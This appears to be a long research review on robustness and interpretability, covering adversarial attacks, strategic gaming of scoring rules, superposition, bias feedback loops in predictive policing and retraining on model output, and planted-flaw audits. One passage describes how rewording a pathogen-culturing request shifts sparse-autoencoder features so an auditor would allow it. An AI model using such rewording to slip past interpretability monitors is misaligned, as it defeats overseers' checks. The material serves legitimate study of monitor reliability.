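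The point about enlarged pictures is fair. The calculation above depends on the original log-odds, which is only 2, being small compared with the summed sizes of the weights, which is 78.4. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a similar condition, that small attacks are possible when the score is much smaller than the length of the weight vector. In experiments on neural networks, reported in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that attacks do get easier as the number of inputs grows. They leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

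The owner of a linear model can read its weights and add them up to find exactly how far any attack of a given size could move the score, which the owner can't learn from held-out data. The advantage over outside testing is small, though. If the classifier reports its scores, a tester can recover all 784 weights and the constant with 785 queries by changing one input at a time.

### Many weak features or one strong one

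The scorecard resists tiny changes because it relies on a few strong inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a case in which this matters more than anything someone could see by reading the model. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One feature is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the many other features, say 10,000, equals 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

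Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06, far less than the noise in each one, reverses the average and cuts the accuracy to about 0.1%. A rule that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% accuracy under the same attack.

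Both rules are simple enough to state in a sentence, yet one of them fails under attack. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that on this data any classifier, readable or not, loses robustness as it gains accuracy. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary examples is right at most 19% of the time under this attack.

Knowing which features are weak can help a developer choose a more robust model. Using pictures of handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier only on the pixels that correlated fairly well with the label. The classifier was robust but somewhat less accurate. However, a developer can calculate those correlations from the data without examining the inside of a model.

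### Gaming a published rule

A few large changes are the greater danger for the lender, particularly if applicants know the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do better. If it selects pupils on that basis, parents who find out can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier $f$ that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each person. A player called Contestant, who has true features $x$ and knows $f$, can then change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. Contestant chooses

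$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y \; f(y) - c(x,y),$$

and Jury wants $f(\Delta(x))$ to match the right decision for the original $x$. Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2, so Contestant changes features only if that costs less than 2.

Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 150 books, and each new book costs a family 0.02. A family will buy up to 99 books to get in. If the school publishes a threshold of 150, every family with 51 or more gets in. If it publishes a threshold of 249, a family with 150 books buys 99 more and gets in, while a family with 149 would need 100 and doesn't bother. The school then admits exactly the families it wanted, even though everybody knows the rule, but some deserving families have to buy books they don't need.

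The calculation works only if the school knows what a book costs and every family faces the same cost. If books are a smaller sacrifice for richer families, a single threshold can't separate the homes correctly.

In the example, the cost depends only on the difference between a value assigned to the new position and a value assigned to the old one. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable and give an efficient algorithm for them that comes as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. For general costs, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the game as one case of a wider problem, in which predictions change the data they are meant to predict.

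Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the assumed costs of gaming were only roughly right. This is encouraging, but the researchers simulated the gaming with a cost model rather than observing how spammers responded to a published rule.

Companies often keep scoring rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues call this "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. They hope that a classifier designed with gaming in mind can match a secret one, but accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary.

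Secrecy and readability are separate choices. A lender can use a scorecard that its staff understand but applicants never see, or publish the weights of a network that nobody understands. But a five-item rule is easier to pass on by word of mouth, and applicants can act on it without a computer. The lender can also check it more easily for items that are easy to fake. For example, the lender would quickly see that a rule rewards higher credit limits, which people use to game credit scores without becoming more able to repay. Spotting such an item helps the lender only if it can replace the item with one that is harder to fake and about as informative.

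### Robust networks and legible gradients

For neural networks, researchers have found a closer connection between resisting attacks and being understandable. Much of the evidence comes from adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs altered to cause as much error as possible. If $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\delta$ the attacker's change, they look for

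$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right].$$

A simple kind of saliency map plots the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss changes when each pixel changes slightly. For ordinary networks, this map looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues found that after adversarial training, it matches what people see as relevant much better.

A line of algebra suggests why the two might go together. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the worst loss an attacker can cause is approximately

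$$L(x,y;\theta) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Adversarial training therefore penalises large gradients, which an attack can exploit as it exploited the linear classifier's large total weights. A network can reduce the penalty by ignoring pixels that help only slightly, which would remove some of the noise from the picture. Developers can also penalise the gradients directly, as Ross and Doshi-Velez did. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) cites their work, and work by Etmann and colleagues on smoothing attributions, as examples of interpretability methods that also defend against attacks.

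Legible gradients can arise without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers. So robustness itself, or something that usually accompanies it, seems to produce legible gradients.

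Readable gradients can also lead to robustness. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have gradients that match human perception. The classifiers became significantly more robust, and robustness increased as the match became closer.

An auditor still can't conclude from sensible-looking gradients that a network is robust. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret's proof that someone can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. This is possible because the probabilities depend only on differences between class scores. Adding the same function of the image to the scores for "cat" and "dog" changes the gradient of each score but leaves every prediction the same, including those on adversarial inputs. Ganz and colleagues got robustness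 because their training changed what the classifiers computed.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that alignment with human perception rises with robustness only up to an intermediate level and then declines. The evidence that robust models are legible is also weaker than the evidence that they are robust. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, warns that claims about robust models matching human vision rest mostly on researchers' visualisations, and that testing them properly would require human subjects. A saliency map that looks like a dog may help someone guess what a network responds to, but the network's millions of weights remain uninterpreted.

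Adversarial training may also affect overfitting. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on handwritten digits, but reduced it when there were many.

### Superposition as a possible common cause

Superposition is a way for a network to represent more features than it has dimensions. Many researchers think of each feature as a direction in the space of a network's activations. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold many more that overlap slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed a small network storing five features in two dimensions, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

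Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so fully activating one feature makes each neighbour look 31% active. The network can filter out this interference with a threshold. This works well if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, because little interference builds up. Arranging features this way also makes the network hard to interpret, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated features.

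An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose a network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions and any two directions overlap by about 0.2, roughly the minimum for that many directions. The attacker changes 99 features by 0.05 each, choosing the signs so that all the interference raises the reading of the remaining feature. The reading rises by $99 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.99$, so an absent feature looks almost fully present before any threshold applies. This is the same sum as for the linear classifier, with overlaps in place of weights.

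If superposition were the main cause of adversarial inputs, reducing it would make a network both easier to read and harder to attack. Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on toy networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. They made the features sparser, which increased superposition, and attacked the networks by changing each input by up to a tenth of the average input's norm. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

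Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much this explains in real networks, since there are good explanations that don't involve superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Arora et al. (2026), likewise notes that the attack formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of vulnerability. The digit classifier above has no hidden layer in which to pack features, yet small changes still fool it, so superposition isn't necessary for vulnerability.

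Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the best evidence that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable to attack. They trained networks to pick the class with the most evidence in a list of numbers, and passed the information through a narrow layer. When the layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, the directions for different classes overlapped. Stevinson and colleagues worked out the best attack from those overlaps, and a standard attack algorithm found almost the same one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had a dimension for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

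The overlaps also explained why an attack on one network often works on another. When correlations in the training data forced networks into similar arrangements, 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 5% when the data allowed any arrangement.

In image classifiers the effect was weaker and depended on how much the layer compressed the information. Stevinson and colleagues compared the overlaps between classes with the pattern of each successful attack. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and only 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. Weight decay is a common remedy for overfitting that keeps weights small. Increasing it without a narrow layer raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. So a treatment for overfitting might make this kind of attack more important, although the correlation describes the pattern of successful attacks,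 not how many succeed.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for the reverse effect, that making a network robust reduces superposition. They found it in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Nobody can measure or control superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so there they trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activations and took a lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. The more robust versions had lower errors. A strong attack also increased the number of active features in the last layer from about 126 to 351, as they would expect if attacks exploit interference.

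Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of another reason for the lower errors, but robust networks might represent less information, which would be easier to reconstruct whether or not the directions overlapped. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, offers some support for this explanation. He gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak ones. If this explanation is right, superposition falls because the training removes fragile features and leaves fewer to represent. His setup partly determined the result, since he made the weak features 30 times smaller than the strong ones and studied only levels of sparsity at which adversarially trained networks consistently dropped more features.

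Bereska and colleagues found a more serious problem for the hypothesis. They, too, trained sparse autoencoders, but used them to count features. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of all activation, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

Four features with equal shares count as 4, while one feature with 97% and three with 1% each count as about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

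Adversarial training sometimes increased this measure while making the networks more robust. The number of features as much as doubled on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Larger networks tended to gain features, while smaller ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features, and late layers had as many as four times the original number afterward.

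Bereska and colleagues warn that their feature count depends on the autoencoder's quality and is better for comparing networks than as a literal total. A network could also have more features but less harmful interference between them. Gorton and Lewis suspected this when some of their robust networks did better than their level of superposition predicted. Even so, the prediction that robust networks always contain less superposition looks wrong. Attackers can exploit interference in small networks, but nobody has shown how much of a large network's vulnerability it causes.

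### When the interpretation itself is fragile

An attacker may also try to change what an auditor sees. Researchers who interpret language models often train a replacement network, a simpler stand-in for part of the model, and study that instead. Sparse autoencoders are one type, and transcoders, which reproduce a layer's output from its input, are another. Researchers then label each feature in the replacement based on the inputs that activate it. These labels describe the model only to the extent that the replacement performs the same computation.

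Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether these readings change when the text is reworded. In one example, an auditor reading the features active on a sentence about culturing a pathogen would block the request. After a minor rewording, the most active features concerned workplace culture, and the same auditor would allow it.

They repeated the test on replacement networks for five families of open-weight models. For each sentence, they compared the 20 most active features before and after a change, using the Jaccard index (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either). Replacing one word with a dictionary synonym reduced the index to between 0.27 and 0.70 in the worst layer, which means roughly 8 to 17 of the features remained among the 20 most active. Paraphrasing the whole sentence reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.38,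 or roughly 2 to 11 features. The autoencoder for GPT-2, a small, old language model, did worst in both tests.

Some of this change may be legitimate, because a dictionary synonym can have a different meaning in context, and the features should change if the model processes the new sentence differently. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of the one-word replacements, so part of the fragility comes from the model rather than its interpretation.

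To separate the two, Ladner and Althoff set out a formal test of whether a replacement stays close to the model. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a set of activations that includes those produced by reworded versions of a sentence. For an autoencoder $\text{SAE}$, they look for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\max_i \left| h_i - \text{SAE}(h)_i \right| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

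Trying more rewordings can never prove a limit on a network's error, because the set of inputs contains infinitely many points. Researchers instead use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on everything the network could output over the whole set. The true worst-case error lies between the largest error that attacks find and the limit that the verifier proves.

Ladner and Althoff proved that the autoencoder's error in the first layer of GPT-2 was below 1 on average. This offers limited reassurance, because rewording changed the model's own activations by similar amounts. In later layers, both the proven limits and the errors found by attack were larger, and they think these are arguably too large for meaningful interpretation.

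Retraining the autoencoder with the verifier's limits as part of the loss reduced the proven error by about 90%. It also left an average of only 13.9 features active, 81% fewer than before. But only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 after rewording, so a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a stable list of features. Nor does a stable list guarantee a small error, because an autoencoder that always displayed the same harmless features would pass any stability test while revealing nothing about the model.

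To certify an interpretation in this sense, an auditor needs proof that the replacement stays close to the model and that its main features persist across the whole set of inputs. The model itself must also be robust, because a faithful replacement changes whenever the model does. So far the proofs cover one layer at a time, for activations near those of particular sentences. Linking the layers into a proof for a whole model would require larger sets than Ladner and Althoff could handle. At one layer of GPT-2, the sets would need to be about five times larger. Even with a certificate, the labels could be wrong, or the replacement could lack a feature for some dangerous behaviour.

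These results concern labelled features in replacement networks and don't apply directly to jailbreak-detection probes, which read the model's own activations. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that their findings could in principle help someone mislead an auditor. More generally, knowledge of a model's internals can help attackers.

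## Theory and simulation: whether inspection stops bias from feeding on itself

A lender can read its scorecard and spot an item that is easy to fake. Bias can be harder to find by reading a model, because it can grow in the data the model's decisions produce while the model's rule stays the same.

### Measuring amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed a simple measure of bias amplification. They studied models that label photographs with an activity or an object and with the gender of the person shown. For an activity or object $o$ and a gender $g$, let $c(o,g)$ be the number of pictures with both labels. The bias score is

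$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}.$$

In the training pictures, a woman was the cook in about 66% of cooking scenes. The trained model put a woman in 84% of them, an amplification of 0.18. For the average, Zhao and colleagues pair each activity or object with the gender it favours in the training data and compute

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{(o,g):\; b^*(o,g) > 1/|G|} \left(\tilde{b}(o,g) - b^*(o,g)\right),$$

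where $b^*$ is the score in the training data, $\tilde{b}$ is the score in the model's labels for new pictures, $|O|$ is the number of activities or objects, and $|G|$ is the number of genders, here two.

The average amplification was 0.050 across 212 activities and 0.036 across 66 objects. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but those already skewed toward one gender tended to become more skewed. For example, men did the tuning in 87.8% of the training pictures of that activity, and the model labeled the person tuning as a man every time.

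Computing this score doesn't require looking inside the model, and neither does seeing one reason it rises. If pictures are too blurred to show who is cooking, a model trained for accuracy does best by always answering "woman", which is right 66% of the time. Answering "woman" for a random 66% of them would preserve the ratio of women to men but be right only 55% of the time.

The repair that Zhao and colleagues tested also works on outputs. It adjusts the model's scores over a whole batch of pictures until the gender ratio for each activity is, as far as possible, within 0.05 of the training ratio. On test pictures, this cut amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method doesn't require a diagnosis, but it is designed only to restore the ratio in the training data, however biased that is.

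Their score can't distinguish a model that mistakes male cooks for women from one that sees a woman and guesses that she is cooking. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, separate the two. To measure the second error, they compare how often the model assigns a label $T$ to members of a group $A$ with how often the data do:

$$\Delta = P(\hat{T}=1 \mid A=1) - P(T=1 \mid A=1).$$

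Wang and Russakovsky reverse the sign of the change for groups that have the label less often than chance would predict, then average the changes. Suppose 30% of the women and 20% of the men in the data are cooking, and the model labels 40% and 15% of them as cooking. The changes of +10 and −5 points count as 10 and 5, so the amplification is 7.5 points. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) explains that a negative result means the model dampens the bias in its data. Wang and Russakovsky don't offer their measure as the best test of fairness, and it would be a poor one alone, since a model that exactly copies a biased dataset scores zero.

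In a feedback loop, each model trains on the previous model's output, so the training data changes every round. If each model adds 3 points to the disparity it learned, five rounds add 15 points. Someone who compares each model only with its own training data will see a 3-point increase every time.

### Two districts and one patrol

In a hypothetical city, two districts have equal numbers of crimes. Past records list 60 incidents in the first district and 40 in the second, perhaps because police used to spend more time in the first. Each day the city's only patrol goes to the district with more records and logs one incident there. After 100 days the first district has 160 records and the second still has 40, so the first district's share has risen from 60% to 80%. After 1,000 days its share is 96%.

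Anyone can read this rule, which fits on one line and doesn't mention race or income. But the same rule is much less harmful if the records come from residents who phone in every incident. Suppose each district produces one call every two days, wherever the patrol goes. After 100 days the records stand at 110 and 90, and the first district's share has fallen to 55%. The rule and the starting records are the same in both cases, so inspecting the rule can't distinguish them.

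Held-out data doesn't help either. If the city holds back some of the patrol's new records and checks whether the rule predicted the right district, the rule scores 100%, because the patrol logs incidents only where the rule sends it.

### The urn model

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed a gentler rule, which sends patrols to each district in proportion to its share of the records. They represented the records as balls in an urn, coloured by district. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district, and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, which happens with probability $\lambda$, they add another ball of the same colour.

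When both districts have the same crime rate, the first district's share settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 60 and 40 balls, that value averages 60% and usually falls between 50% and 70%. On average, then, proportional patrols neither enlarge nor reduce the initial disparity, however long they continue, and the police never learn that the crime rates are equal.

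Unequal rates lead to a different result. If districts $A$ and $B$ have $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls and crime rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the next ball added belongs to $A$ with probability

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}.$$

A district's crime rate affects both the records that attract patrols and what those patrols find. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% of the time in the other, the second district eventually gets every patrol.

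"Eventually" in the theorem can mean a very long time. If each district starts with 50 records and we ignore chance fluctuations, the second district's share would reach 90% only after more than a trillion records. The theorem is a greater concern when crime rates differ more or when old records drop out, which gives new ones more influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share converged to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

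Reports from residents reduce the error. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as patrol discoveries, the formula in the paper gives the busier area about 60% of patrols. But residents don't report crime equally everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only victims' reports. Districts where victims reported less got fewer predicted hotspots than their crime warranted.

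Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the patrols' discoveries. If patrols go to district $A$ 90% of the time, the police drop 90% of the incidents discovered there, and only 10% of those discovered in $B$. With patrol probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the expected additions are

$$p_A \lambda_A p_B \quad\text{and}\quad p_B \lambda_B p_A,$$

and their ratio is $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$, the true ratio of the crime rates. Alternatively, the police can keep every incident and divide its weight by the probability of a patrol, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely to be sampled than others.

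The correction doesn't work if patrols always go to the district with more records. They never visit the second district, so they collect no new data there to reweight. A city that uses such a rule must send some patrols to the second district before the correction can work.

Ensign and colleagues also applied their correction to PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will happen. PredPol predicts the rate in an area $r$ at time $t$ as

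$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)},$$

a background rate $\mu_r$ plus a boost from each past incident at time $t_i$. The parameter $\theta$ sets the size of the boost and $\omega$ how quickly it fades. In simulations of a year of patrols, the uncorrected forecasts fluctuated wildly between runs and didn't settle at the true ratio. After the researchers filtered the incidents, the forecasts varied around that ratio, though they remained noisy. The filter uses only PredPol's inputs and predictions and leaves its workings untouched. It also relies on a generous assumption, that patrols discover crime in proportion to how much occurs.

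### Simulations of Oakland and Baltimore

Much of this work builds on *To predict and serve?* (2016), in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of PredPol against drug crime in Oakland, California. They ran a public version of the algorithm on police records from 2010 to predict crime in 2011, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. They compared the results with a map of drug use based on census and survey data. The police records were already very uneven. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) reports 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere.

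The surveys suggested that drug use was spread much more widely across the city. Lum and Isaac's organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, concludes in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* that the program would have sent officers back to communities they were already over-policing. When the simulated patrols found additional crime in the targeted places, the algorithm recommended those places even more.

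The map is based on the assumption that people commit drug offences where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* defends this as reasonable because about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. It also says, correctly, that the feedback loop would arise even if the map were wrong. But the claim that police were overlooking drug crime in other neighbourhoods depends on the map being accurate.

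A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when human analysts chose the hotspots and days when an algorithm did. Semsar and colleagues object that the trial didn't examine where police would concentrate after long use of the algorithm, when a feedback loop would matter.

Their own simulation of Baltimore compares predictive policing with hot spots policing, an older, simpler method that sends officers where recorded crime is high. Both developed feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, the predictive systems were more accurate and on average less biased, but their bias grew faster. When trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, PredPol and one simpler method sent more officers on average to White neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result. So the simpler method wasn't safer over that period, and nobody could have inferred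 the direction of the bias from the formula alone.

Researchers disagree about whether to blame the model or the data. Chapman and colleagues, whose work Semsar and colleagues review, ran PredPol on crimes scattered at random and saw clear hotspots form within 48 days. When they removed the feedback, no hotspots formed. Chapman and colleagues blame the model, but Semsar and colleagues point out that removing the feedback changed only the data entering it.

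### What a reader of the rule might notice

A defender of readable models could reply that a short list of inputs encourages people to ask where the inputs come from. Anyone who reads PredPol's formula can see that it depends entirely on recorded incidents, and might then ask who records them. The same dependence would be easier to miss in a network with thousands of inputs.

The Oakland study partly supports this reply. Lum and Isaac could test the algorithm because its makers had published a version of it. But they exposed the problem by running the algorithm and comparing its forecasts with independent data, which they could also have done with a program they couldn't read. A plain description of the training data would prompt people to ask the question about records just as well, even if the model were unreadable. None of these simulations measured how often people who read a rule go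 on to ask that question.

To detect the loop, the city would have to record whether a patrol discovered each incident or a resident reported it. It would also have to log the system's probability of sending a patrol to each district each day, which Ensign and colleagues' correction requires. The city should send some patrols to districts chosen at random, so that this probability is never zero. Similar gaps in data affect lenders, who don't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and welfare-fraud models trained on cases that investigators chose to open.

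Random patrols give unbiased evidence, but collecting enough of it may take a long time. The city would need nearly 15,000 random visits to each district to have an 80% chance of distinguishing crime rates of 10% and 11% at the 5% significance level. It could also compare its records with a survey of residents, or simulate the feedback loop before using the system. *FairSense* (2025) simulates such a loop by modelling a system together with its environment, and measures how unfairness in the allocation of patrols increases over time.

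### People who absorb a system's bias

Feedback can also pass through the people who use a system. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, 50 people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but they classified 53% of all the sets as sad. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

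New participants then gave their own answer to each set, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. The share of sets they called sad before seeing the network's answer rose from about 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

| What participants saw | What they were told | "Sad" in first block | "Sad" in last block |
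|---|---|---|---|
| Network's answers | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network's answers | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People's answers | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |

So the network's more biased answers and the "AI" label both contributed.

Glickman and Sharot traced the network's part in this to noise in its training labels. When they switched 3% of otherwise correct labels to "sad", the network reproduced the 3-point bias. When they gave it random labels with the same 3-point lean, it classified every set as sad. As with the blurred pictures of cooks, always choosing the more common answer is the most accurate strategy when the input doesn't help predict the label.

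In another experiment, people estimated how many dots were moving to the right, and accurate algorithms improved their judgements. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the effects were equally large. Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85% showed White men. People who looked at these pictures became more likely to pick a White man as the probable financial manager, while people who looked at abstract patterns didn't.

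These experiments trace bias from people to a network and back to people. An auditor could detect the network's bias without looking inside it, by comparing its 65% with the true 50%. But no method of inspecting a network can reveal the bias that participants picked up from it. To detect that, a company would have to measure its staff's unaided judgements before and after they began using the system. If it retrains the system on their corrections without taking these measurements, it may mistake the system's own bias for independent human feedback.

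Something similar can happen when people accept a system's choices. *LLM Biases* (2026) shows theoretically that when users delegate choices to an AI system, retraining on those choices makes later ones more concentrated.

### Language models trained on model output

Language models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested what this does to gender bias in a small model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on 27,752 human-written professional biographies and had it complete new ones from their opening words. They then trained it on the results and repeated the cycle five times.

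After each round, the model read human-written biographies it hadn't trained on and chose between the person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. A score based on the gap between its success rates for men and women rose from 13.18 to 19.38 over the five rounds. The gap widened in men's favour for professions such as professor, and in women's favour for nurses. The score stayed at about 11 to 13 for a model trained repeatedly on human-written biographies.

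Proskurina and colleagues say the bias grew silently, because the model's perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55. But they measured perplexity on each round's training text, most of which the model had written itself, so the improvement is unsurprising. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 32%, which a developer would notice. Their point holds better for the first round, when the gender gap rose to 15.84 and the knowledge score hardly moved. The gender gap also did not grow steadily. When the model wrote whole biographies from three examples, the gap peaked at 18.82 in the second round and was back to 13.45 by the fifth, when the knowledge score had fallen to about the level of guessing.

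Other traits often don't grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues gave each model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs. The trait rose by at least 15 points out of 100 in only 12 of the 270 trials that used documents as training data. In one setting with chat responses, adding two examples to the original 24 made the trait decay instead of grow.

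Traits grew much more reliably when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to prefer its own recent outputs, as a company might if its users preferred them. Restarting from the original model each time mostly stopped the growth, so they suggest limiting continual training as a defence. They didn't study demographic bias, but their results suggest that feedback loops don't always amplify a model's traits.

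Developers can also mix in human text. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that a relatively small amount of real data stabilises repeated training. A stable result can still be badly biased, however. Suppose human text has a disparity of $r$, each model adds $k$ points to the disparity it learned, and a share $\alpha$ of every training set is human text. The disparity in the training data then settles at

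$$r + \frac{(1-\alpha)k}{\alpha}.$$

If each model adds 2 points to the disparity in its training data, the disparity in the training set settles 2 points above its original level when half the text is human-written, and 18 points above when only a tenth is.

Neither Proskurina and colleagues nor Roe and colleagues tested whether inspecting the models' internals would have stopped the drift. The closest evidence is about whether inspection tools keep working as a model drifts. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two language models, then trained the models for five generations on their own text. The original autoencoders became steadily worse at reconstructing the smaller model's activations, compared with a version of that model trained on human text. In the larger model, the effect depended on the layer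 and was greatest in a late one.

Retraining the autoencoders largely restored the reconstruction, but in the smaller model it didn't restore the usefulness of individual features. A probe that read all the features could still recover the information it needed, while one that read only the best few did worse than before. Gupte and colleagues use a simplified case to explain how this can happen. Rotating the axes of a map leaves every town in place, but a town's distance east of the origin now depends on both of its old coordinates. Similarly, information once held in a single feature can spread over many without any loss in reconstruction. Results for the larger model were mixed.

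Ordinary fine-tuning may cause a related problem. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) cites earlier work on GPT-2 and Llama-2 that located demographic bias in particular components and found that the location can shift after fine-tuning. A developer who edits out a gender direction, or monitors a feature labelled "gender", would therefore need to check after each round of training that it still tracks gender. That check requires text labelled by gender, which the developer could also use to measure the gender gap in the model's outputs directly.

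## Controlled experiments: whether inspection finds flaws in a model

To measure how often inspection finds flaws, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. When an inspector finds nothing wrong with a deployed model, often nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the inspector missed something. Researchers therefore train a flaw into a model, confirm that it is there, and give the model to people or programs that don't know what the flaw is. They can then score the answers and compare inspectors who have a particular tool with those who don't.

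The weakness of this method is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. This matters a great deal in the experiments on language models.

### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who has to check a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the model relies on a tag that a hospital prints on its images. The paper examines whether post-hoc explanations would reveal this.

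Researchers trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and tell ten dog breeds apart. To plant a flaw, they altered the training images of a single class by adding a hospital tag, adding a striped pattern or blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag "MGH" on the pre-puberty images, so a model could identify that class from the tag alone.

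To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they computed a spurious score. Let $f$ be the classifier, $c$ the altered class and $x$ an image without the tag. The score is

$$P\big(f(x \text{ with the tag added}) = c \;\big|\; f(x) \neq c\big).$$

A score of 0.9 means that adding the tag switches the model's prediction to pre-puberty for 90% of the images it had put in other classes. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

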